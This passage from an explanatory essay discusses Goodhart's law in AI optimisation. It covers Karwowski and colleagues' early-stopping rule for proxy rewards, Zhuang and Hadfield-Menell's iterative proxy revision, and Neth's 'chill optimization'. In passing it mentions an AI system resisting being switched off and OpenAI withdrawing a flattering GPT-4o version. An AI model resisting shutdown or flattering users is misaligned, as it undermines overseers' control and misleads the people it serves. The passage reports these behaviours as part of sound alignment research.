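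Developers could also optimise a proxy normally and stop before it does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for when to stop. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which total reward increases fastest.

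At first, the system can improve by moving straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches a limit, such as when it already never takes a certain action and so can't take it any less often, and it has to turn and move along the boundary of what is possible. More turns follow, and each can take it away from the direction of the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the system's path has turned by φ from the proxy's direction, its angle from the true reward's direction is at most φ + θ. The true reward keeps rising as long as this is less than 90 degrees. If θ is 30 degrees, a turn of 50 degrees is safe, but after a turn of 70 degrees the true reward might fall. The developer can find the stopping point without seeing the true reward, because it comes when

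cos φ < sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, this means stopping once a step of a given size raises the proxy by less than half as much as it could without boundaries.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated environments such as small grids. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases without the rule, and never did so with it. However, stopping early lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, stopping as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle would fall, even if most would still rise.

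The guarantee also requires a correct upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as ordinary optimisation in the worst case. Developers could use expert judgements to help estimate θ, but experts may have no settled view of a strange outcome. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using the rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, so that optimisation could continue with a better proxy.

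Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly revising the proxy based on each feature's sensitivity, meaning how much true value changes for a given use of resources. At each stage, the proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system holds everything else constant. The system then moves resources from the feature where they do least good to the one where they do most.

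Suppose people value happiness, beauty and friendship equally, and their levels x, y and z must satisfy 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 28. They start with 4 of happiness, 2 of beauty and 3 of friendship, for a total of 9. A small increase in happiness adds four times as much to the left side of the constraint as the same increase in beauty. If the system trades happiness for beauty until both are at about 3.32, the total rises to 9.64. A small increase in friendship now adds the least to the left side, so the next proxy includes friendship. Repeating this process raises the total to its maximum of about 9.67.

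Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their Compactness condition, this process reaches the best feasible state. Neth objects that the process requires people to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to true value, and that people who could do this would have little need for a proxy. They must also hold unmeasured features constant, which may be impossible.

Neth considers a less demanding approach he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things start getting worse, then look for a better proxy and try again. They don't need to know how good the world is, only whether it is improving. The approach may never reach the best result, and the first proxy might do harm immediately, but it avoids continuing with a proxy that has clearly failed. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

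Neth's objection to his own proposal is that people may not notice when things get worse, because the harm may be hard to measure or take years to appear. Even if people notice a decline, the cause could be something else, such as a natural disaster. An AI system might also resist being switched off, although Neth thinks preventing this is probably easier than constructing an ideal proxy for every state of the world.

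In a morally underdefined situation, people may see everything that is happening and still not know whether it is an improvement. If a town's residents were gradually replaced by contented but imperfect copies, some people might call it a disaster and others a cure for death. A rule that stops a process only when people agree it has made things worse would let the replacement continue. Armstrong's default penalty would count against the replacement from the start, though it might also delay a change people would later welcome.
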